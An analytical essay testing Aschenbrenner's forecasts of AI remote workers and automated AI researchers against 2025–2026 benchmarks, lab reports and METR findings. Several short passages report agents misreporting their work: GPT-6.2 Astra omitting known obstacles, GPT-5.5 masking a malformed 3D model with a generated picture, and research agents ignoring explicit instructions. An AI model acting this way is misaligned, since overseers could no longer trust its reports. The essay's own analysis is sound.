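A language model stores knowledge in two places. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it learned from trillions of words. Its context window holds the text it is currently working with and empties when the session ends. People who study a textbook gradually turn what they read into lasting skill, but Aschenbrenner notes that models have no equivalent way to move what they read in context into their weights. He thought a long enough window might make this unnecessary, since a company could load its documents and message history into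 it. Windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 32,000 with GPT-4 and more than a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week, so a million tokens is about four weeks of thought. He also allows a new hire about a month to become useful, by which time the context window would be full. Models can get around this by writing notes to a file and rereading them, but then they have to judge what is worth writing down. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, lists memory and continuous learning among the functions that AI seems to lack, but calls the list debatable because ChatGPT does have a form of memory.

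The main tests of remote work give an agent a day at most, so they can't show whether it gets better at a job over a month. Some measure smaller parts of onboarding. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, gives an agent tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, along with folders full of files from unrelated projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the best score in February 2026 as 30 per cent, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. This is some evidence that a messy workplace is hard for models, but Mercor also refined the tasks to make them difficult for AI, so the mess may explain only part of the low score.

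A new employee also has to notice when something is missing and ask, which HiL-Bench tests. In late October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the benchmark with about 80 per cent on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger on most other tests, scored 65 per cent.

### Working for weeks

In 2024 a model usually answered at once or after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Aschenbrenner compared each token to a word of internal monologue and asked what a model might do with millions of them. His table converts tokens into human working time at the same rate of 100 tokens a minute.

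| Tokens spent on a task | Equivalent working time | Increase over ChatGPT in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 order of magnitude |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 2 orders |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 orders |
| Millions | Several months | 4 orders |

GPT-4 couldn't use the lower rows because it got stuck or lost track of what it was doing. Aschenbrenner thought this was natural, since the internet contains very few complete records of a person's thinking during a month-long project. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its errors.

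He estimated the value of 4 orders of magnitude of test-time compute from an experiment in Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Each program combined a trained network with a search through possible moves before every turn, so Jones could vary the compute used for training and for play separately. On a 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times more training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A factor of fifteen is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so 4 extra orders of compute during play would replace 4 ÷ 1.2, or a little over 3, orders of training compute. He based his figure of 3 orders for a model that can think for months on this calculation.

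This estimate has problems even if we accept the analogy with a board game. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, so 4 orders is well outside the tested range. Each program's strength also levelled off as its search grew. And Jones cautions that the results may be smooth because Hex has simple rules.

By 2026, models were spending tokens on the scale that Aschenbrenner had hoped for. One test where this is visible is Agents' Last Exam, which collects long tasks from 55 professional fields. The agent operates real software, and a grader compares its output with a hidden reference, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists the total output of each model on the 122 public tasks. If each total covers one attempt at every task, these are the averages:

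| Model | Tokens per task | Working time by Aschenbrenner's conversion | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42,000 | 7 hours | 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 84,000 | 14 hours | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 176,000 | 29 hours | 43.4% |

The models had gained 2 to 3 of the 4 orders of magnitude and still failed more than half of the tasks. Opus 5.5 wrote four times as much as Astra and passed about the same number. Because the models differ and ran in different software, we can't infer what extra tokens would do for any one of them. But the results suggest that the conversion from tokens to working time overstates how much working time the tokens represent.

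*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a better way to measure how much the extra thinking helps. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the best one, it should beat an agent that makes a single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, a difference of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Repeated attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and an agent that gains less than this by continuing to work would have done better to start again. The comparison assumes that somebody can pick out the best attempt, which is easy in Hex and in much programming but hard for a report or a building design.

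### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner called computer use perhaps the most straightforward of the three. He expected models would soon join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and use the same applications as their colleagues.

He was close to right about short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on a verified version of OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop tasks that take people a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published in June by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading the right amount off untidy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who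 is simulated by another program.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which determine the partial score, and counts as complete only if the agent satisfies all of them. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6 per cent of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8 per cent. Since a completed task earns full marks, it must have averaged about 43 per cent on the ones it failed. GPT-5.5 used less than a fifth as many tokens and levelled off near 13 per cent.

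The agents dropped constraints stated in their instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write the code. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Completion fell almost to zero on the longest workflows, though partial scores stayed high. The problem Aschenbrenner listed under computer use is therefore mostly one of keeping track of a long task, which belongs with his other two ingredients. He did expect the ingredients to be connected, and wrote that models would need test-time compute to make the most of a computer.

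These results are from June, and newer models have probably improved on them. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model sets a new frontier in computer and browser use. The official tests may also have held agents back, because most of them allowed only the screen, mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could also use a command line on the same machine, which is often quicker for searching files. An employer wouldn't care which method the agent used, but a command line doesn't help when an agent has forgotten a constraint.

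### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests published weeks apart in autumn 2025 seemed to give opposite answers about whether AI could do remote work. One of them, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covered 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a price quotation for a medical-equipment customer. Experts then compared the model's document with one by a professional. The leading model at first, Claude Opus 4.1, won 47 per cent of these comparisons, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent and tied another 14 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham.

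In the other test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5 per cent of projects. This share is the automation rate. The test uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include product animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5, and charged a median of $200. The agent received the client's brief and files for each project. Evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job.

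Several explanations for the difference are weak. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give one set of instructions and grade one set of files, so the difference can't come from the index requiring conversation. The length of the work probably doesn't explain it either, although GDPval tasks take people only about seven hours. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had built the index with Scale AI, reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that agents did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. If anything, the success rate rose slightly with length. Early agents also had only an hour per project and poorly equipped computers, but Brand and Burnham report that a model tested after large improvements to both still scored only about 4 per cent.

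The kind of product matters much more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office documents, which is what language models learned from. Remote Labor Index projects mostly produce things that evaluators can look at or listen to, partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that was hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Models are weaker with images and three-dimensional objects than with text.

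Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also uses the briefs that clients actually sent, whereas GDPval's experts spell out what they want. Whole projects leave less room for error than single documents, because one bad file spoils the job. A freelancer might have to deliver a floor plan, a 3D model and several renders that all show the same house. Of the early RLI failures that Scale analysed, 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent between files. Some projects failed in more than one way.

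Since then the gap has narrowed much faster than the first result suggested.

| Date | Best agent on the Remote Labor Index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Late October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news article. At that rate, Fable 5.2 matched the freelancer on about 99 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 for the first leader. The Center for AI Safety says the rate doubles every three months, which fits the table, but from 41% it can double only once more.

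Better set-ups produced some of this progress. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. But with much the same set-up, GPT-5.5 achieved a rate of 6.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 a rate of 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 a rate of 15.8 per cent, so the choice of model still made a large difference. That counts against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a model only slightly better than GPT-4 might be enough once its hobbles were removed.

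The index is weaker evidence about long projects than its average of 29 hours suggests. A freelancer may spend 60 hours on the details of an animation that software can produce in minutes. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* takes much less time, but each step depends on the ones before it, and agents did worse on such tasks as the work got longer. Aschenbrenner's "weeks" could mean either kind of work. Agents already do projects that take people a week, but that is weak evidence that they can make a week of decisions that depend on one another.

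A score of 100 per cent would not establish premise 5 either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, and a freelancer needs much less knowledge of a company than an employee does, so the index barely tests the onboarding problem. Brand and Burnham expected progress on such tests to make AI a better assistant for separate tasks, with people spending more of their time on planning, delegating and checking. That was reasonable when the best agent completed 4 per cent of the projects. At 41 per cent, it is still reasonable for employees, but AI may already compete with freelancers who work from written briefs.

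### How often a worker has to be right

METR's usual time horizon assumes a success rate of 50 per cent, and few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of the assignments. In METR's formula, with h as the 50 per cent horizon and β as the steepness of the curve, a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/4 at 80 per cent success and 1/19 at 95 per cent. The table applies these fractions to a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, about METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The values of β are invented to show how much the results depend on them.

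| β | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 38 minutes |
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 71 minutes | 5 minutes |

So a model that can sometimes do a day and a half of work may be dependable only for tasks of about an hour, or even a few minutes. Errors also accumulate when a project has many parts. If a month's work has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per part, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

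Human employees also make many mistakes, but they can still finish month-long projects because they notice and fix most of them. An agent that did the same could succeed with a much lower success rate on each part. Error detection may therefore be the most important missing skill in premise 5, and the evidence on it is discouraging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.25 per cent, so people had rejected at least 65 per cent of the work it approved. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which made it useful for comparisons, but a company that relied on it would have shipped a lot of bad work.

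In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, and the attractive picture that came with it was from an image generator. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. Failures like this cost an employer much more than an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck, because somebody has to open every file to find them.

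Reliability and ability don't always improve together. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, the model led a widely used index of general ability when Anthropic released it in the summer of 2026, but its hallucination rate on one test of factual knowledge was 50 per cent, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's. Jason Droege, who runs Scale, called reliability the central hurdle for agents in May 2026. TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new Refactoring Leaderboard* reported that Scale's own results supported him, with consistency lagging behind capability. Scale sells evaluations, so it benefits when companies worry about reliability, but other results from the autumn fit the claim. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, the best agent solved 99.4 per cent of a set of long programming tasks, while the best agent on a test of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing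 what it does, managed 59 per cent.

### Whether the value arrives all at once

Aschenbrenner predicted a "sonic boom" in the economic effects. To use models between the chatbot and the drop-in worker, companies would have to do a lot of tedious work changing their workflows and building infrastructure. Drop-in workers would require hardly any of this, because a company could treat them as new staff. He thought they might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the earlier models, so that much of the value would come in a sudden jump.

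No AI remote worker exists yet, so nobody can test the jump itself. The part of the claim about intermediate models can be tested, and freelance platforms are a good place to do it because clients there have almost nothing to integrate. For example, someone who used to pay $80 for a translation can paste the text into a chatbot instead.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog's account of their working paper. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better predictor.

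Other counts show larger drops. Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese news article *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026). The data firm Vollna found that postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, by 32 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3 per cent, against 19.1 per cent for the whole market. These counts of advertisements have no comparison group, so part of the fall may have causes other than AI. Siddiq and Zhang's 7 per cent is probably the safer estimate of language models' effect, though its data end in March.

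Most of this decline came before agents could do freelance projects on their own. In 2025, while writing jobs were disappearing, the best agent completed about 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients were presumably doing small jobs themselves with a chatbot, so intermediate models did produce value without much schlep, at least where the jobs were small and mostly text. The effect came gradually, and AI also created some work. Upwork's generative-AI contracts rose by 90 per cent in a year, though the average payment fell by 13 per cent. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

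Slow adoption by companies is harder to interpret because it has two plausible explanations. One is that agents aren't capable enough. A manager who tries one may find that it forgets instructions and needs constant checking, and so give it only small jobs. The results on reliability and long workflows support this explanation. The other is that organisations are slow to change. Security departments have to approve new software, nobody knows who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and workers have to learn to delegate. The programming results support this explanation, because agents solve nearly all the tasks in some tests and most companies probably don't make full use of that ability yet.

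Defenders of premise 5 often prefer the second explanation, but it supports their case less than it seems to. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is valuable because companies don't have to reorganise around it. If a company has to rebuild its workflows before an agent is useful, the agent is one of his intermediate models, however capable it is. A drop-in worker could go unhired only because of obstacles that would also delay a perfect remote employee, such as legal liability or a distrust of machines.

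Upwork could help to separate the explanations, because many of its clients are small enough to change their habits quickly. The figures so far end in mid-2026, when the best agent completed about one project in six. If demand for the kinds of project that Fable 5.2 can finish is still steady a year from now, slow organisations will be a poor explanation. Clients may instead have found that agents aren't worth using when they have to check every project and only two in five are acceptable.

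## From a remote worker to an automated AI researcher

The companies that develop AI agents are also the best placed to use them, because their researchers know what the models can do and already work almost entirely on computers. If agents can't yet do a job there, slow adoption is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their own research in the autumn of 2026, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's. These measurements are the best evidence so far on premise 6, that AI research is work a drop-in remote worker can do.

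### Aschenbrenner's case for automating research

In the second chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls an AI researcher's job fairly straightforward. Researchers read the literature, come up with ideas, write experiments to test them, interpret the results and start again. He also points out that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple. For example, researchers made large neural networks much easier to train by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers, and by adding a layer's input to its output. A programmer can write either change in a line or two.

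These examples show that a breakthrough can take only a few lines of code, but not that it was easy to find. Researchers could have made a vast number of other one-line changes, and most of those would have done nothing or made the network worse. When the code is that short, nearly all of the work is picking the right line and seeing in noisy results that it helped, which is a large part of research judgement. So the examples give equally good reason to think that agents can build what a researcher asks for and that knowing what to ask for is the hard part.

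Testing every plausible line of research would take a great deal of computation, and Aschenbrenner himself names limited compute for experiments as a bottleneck. He expects automated researchers to get about ten times as much out of the same compute as people do, partly by thinking longer before each run and making fewer coding mistakes.

### The six phases of AI research

His description of the job leaves out decisions such as which projects to drop and how to divide up the computing budget. Epoch AI's six-phase scheme is fuller, and was inspired by O*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, applies the scheme to the company's coding agents. OpenAI's follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish various kinds of task on their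 own. Some of the rates in the table come from reports on the follow-up in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Phase | What it covers | Agents at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Planning was a minimal share of agents' output in August |
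| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Researchers credited people with most of the central ideas |
| Build | Code and datasets | 43% success on research infrastructure, 29% on environments for training and testing models, 25% on inference code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | 79% success at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 58% success |
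| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 69% success |

Agents do badly at inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This may be because the code has to fit into a large existing system and run quickly. Agents are much better at watching a training run for signs of trouble.

An experiment needs several of these phases in a row. If the four rates were independent, an agent that had to build the infrastructure, launch the run, monitor it and analyse the results without help would succeed about 7 per cent of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). Many experiments need no new infrastructure, and without that phase the figure is 16 per cent. The true figures may be higher, because an agent that gets one phase right is probably more likely to get the next one right. But OpenAI acknowledges that failure at any part of the process can hold up all of it,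 and at present people prevent this by stepping in.

The small share of planning in agents' output is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions take few words. A research lead can cancel a project in one sentence, while an agent writing its code may produce thousands of lines. Even if a lab left every decision to agents, they would use most of their tokens on other things. Researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from are more informative.

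### What agents finish without help

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman was more cautious. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as calling both dates "plausible".

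In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the first target. By "research intern" it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't include a success rate. Because the tasks are already defined, it also covers little of the first two phases in Epoch AI's scheme.

The company has also changed its description of the second target. It now says it wants to build an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". That may be a safety commitment that doesn't indicate what the system could do alone. But Aschenbrenner's definition requires a system to do the whole job, and a supervised system could meet the new description without doing that.

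The November figures show fast progress on separate tasks. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight hours. In the six months covered by the September report, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that ended in success.

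OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of difficult ones. If researchers give them one routine task for every four difficult ones, the overall success rate is 24 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 45 per cent, even if the agents are no better.

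The bias could also run the other way. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly fixes this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Some of the gain is surely real, since OpenAI's models improved on many outside tests over the same months, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is.

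The way OpenAI counted successes in September is another reason for caution. It used an AI classifier to judge them and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents tend to do best on tasks with a clear outcome, so this method probably overstates their ability. It would rarely have counted a vague research question where nobody knows for weeks whether the answer was any good.

Researchers at OpenAI find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62 per cent from September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae (2026), a news site. In September, when the figure was 3.1 agent-days per human working day, Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned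 that it measured how much work researchers handed over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Research results haven't grown nearly as fast as the use of agents. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different mixes of tests, and heavy use of agents began only in the middle of 2026. Still, if an agent's working day were worth anything like a researcher's, OpenAI's rate should be higher than Epoch AI's estimate by much more than a sixth.

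### Where the ideas come from

In the November report, OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the main training on text, credited people with every central idea they named and said that models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, the pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a usable product, and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

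This evidence is thin because it comes from a few people's memories of their own work, in a report by the company that sells Codex. But the change appeared where one would expect it first. A pretraining researcher can often check an idea by training a small model and measuring how well it predicts text, while a safety researcher may have no such test. If AI learns research judgement as it learned coding, it should do so earliest in areas where results can be scored quickly and reliably.

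OpenAI's staff still rated agents below people at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it in larger experiments. TechRadar adds that tasks which look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct. The malformed bathroom model had the same problem, but a freelancer's client will see that the bathroom is wrong on opening the files. Such mistakes do more damage in research because a researcher who trusts a faulty measurement may spend the next month's computing budget on it.

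GPT-6.2 Astra may have made this slightly worse. OpenAI classed it as its first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. In the accompanying safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A good research assistant reports obstacles, because they are often what the person in charge most needs to know.

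Peter Kirgis and colleagues, a team based at Princeton with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, directly tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. They published the results in July 2026 and describe them in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main question. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer the questions. The same researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and unambiguously rejected both.

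This design has a large advantage over benchmarks. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't have seen them in training or looked them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. But two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to a different one that was just as good. No human newcomer attempted the same questions in six days, and one who did might well have been rejected too.

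The logs are more informative than the verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading them and found failures that more time wouldn't obviously have fixed:

- The agents proposed directions that the expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them on the strength of poor or synthetic data.
- They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.
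- They ignored explicit instructions, including a strict limit on the length of the paper.
- Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had.

So the agents had some judgement. They could think of good directions and often recognise bad results, but they failed to change their plans in response, and they trusted weak evidence for stopping. These parts of research judgement may not be equally hard to train. A developer could plausibly reward an agent for acting on a criticism it has already written down. It would be much harder to reward it for recognising when a disappointing first result is worth a second try.

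The study tested agents older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. But its result agrees with METR's more recent finding that none of the evaluations models designed were useful.

### Speeding up researchers and replacing them

Agents can make research much faster without being able to do it alone. METR tried to measure how much faster in a report on Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to extracts that Zvi reproduces, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

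METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It credits about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it stresses in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that this number is uncertain. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

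Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working entirely alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but the pace of development could well increase further (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

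The 1.9 is uncertain. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the work could speed things up further than the index has yet shown. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish said that publishing it would give competitors a guide to going faster. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement. METR did depart from Anthropic's account, concluding that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

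The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) had similarly objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

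But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a gain of 1.7 for the company could both be true. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for cases like this. If agents make a share s of the work k times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With k = 12, the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast when s is about 45 per cent. The table shows how the speedup changes as agents take over more of the work.

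| Share of the work that agents speed up | Whole job if agents are 12 times as fast | Whole job if agents take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 10.8 times | 100 times |

By this formula, agents that work 12 times as fast as people would have to do about 98 per cent of the job to bring the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner expects. Agents that did half the job would only double the pace, even if they were infinitely fast. If his forecast that Claude will do 95 per cent of Anthropic's research work by November 2027 came true, research would therefore speed up greatly, even if premise 6 were still false. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

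Anthropic publishes a measure that comes closer to measuring replacement, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which was 26 per cent in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae adds that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. So people have moved from doing to supervising in about a quarter of the work, but the figure doesn't show that Claude has replaced a quarter of the researchers.

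In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they did between 2021 and 2024. In a note giving his own view rather than METR's, Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His reasoning assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

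The case against a small speed-up assumes, roughly, that researchers once split their time evenly between code and everything else, and that they need both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much of everything else, so they would have use for only twice as much code. They merged eight times as much. Either much of the extra code is worth less than the old code, or agents also speed up other parts of the job, or the proportions aren't fixed. A reader who responded to Kwa described something that fits the last explanation. Agents let people test many more product ideas in code at a lower cost, while good ideas turned up about as often as before.

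OpenAI's survey gives another estimate. The company asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If only people mattered, a team that could lose 40 per cent of its members and do equally well would owe a speed-up of 1.67 to its agents (1 ÷ 0.6). But research also needs compute, and economists often describe such a case with the formula

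output = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here L is the number of people, C is the compute, and a is the weight of people in the result. Losing 40 per cent of the people should reduce the team's output as much as losing 30 per cent of the compute, since either loss would reduce it as much as losing the agents. That gives 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a is about 0.41. Either loss would cut output to 81 per cent of its current level, so the agents raise it by about 23 per cent.

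These answers are hypothetical, and a team might miss its colleagues more over three years than over three months. A researcher's willingness to trade also doesn't measure output. Even so, the exercise shows how researchers can value agents enormously while the lab as a whole gains much less. In another survey question, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both questions cover an assistant's worth to a person who keeps their job, so the answers don't show how the agents would do if that person left.

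### Whether judgement or compute holds out longest

People who accept all of these figures still disagree about premise 6, because they disagree about what will happen to the remaining parts of the job. Optimists about automation expect models to acquire research judgement as they have acquired other skills. People have often said a skill would be hard for machines, then watched models acquire it within a few years. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers said he knew better than the agents which ideas were worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last. The change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though small, supports his doubt.

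Judgement may also be easier to train in AI research than in most sciences. An experiment on a small model can finish in hours and produce a numerical result. A company that records its experiments has many examples of ideas and their outcomes, including unpublished failures, and could train a model on them to predict which ideas will work. The model would learn a good deal about choosing the next experiment but much less about choosing a direction for a year, because a company has made only a handful of those choices and can't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

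Sceptics often describe an AI company as a place where these large choices matter most. A few senior people decide which big experiments to run, and everyone else supplies ideas, builds the experiments and reports the results. Agents can speed up the building and suggest more ideas, but the senior people still make the decisions. The big experiments are also limited mostly by chips, and extra labour can't produce more chips in the short run. In the weakest-link model, compute would then be the last requirement still unmet after agents had every necessary skill.

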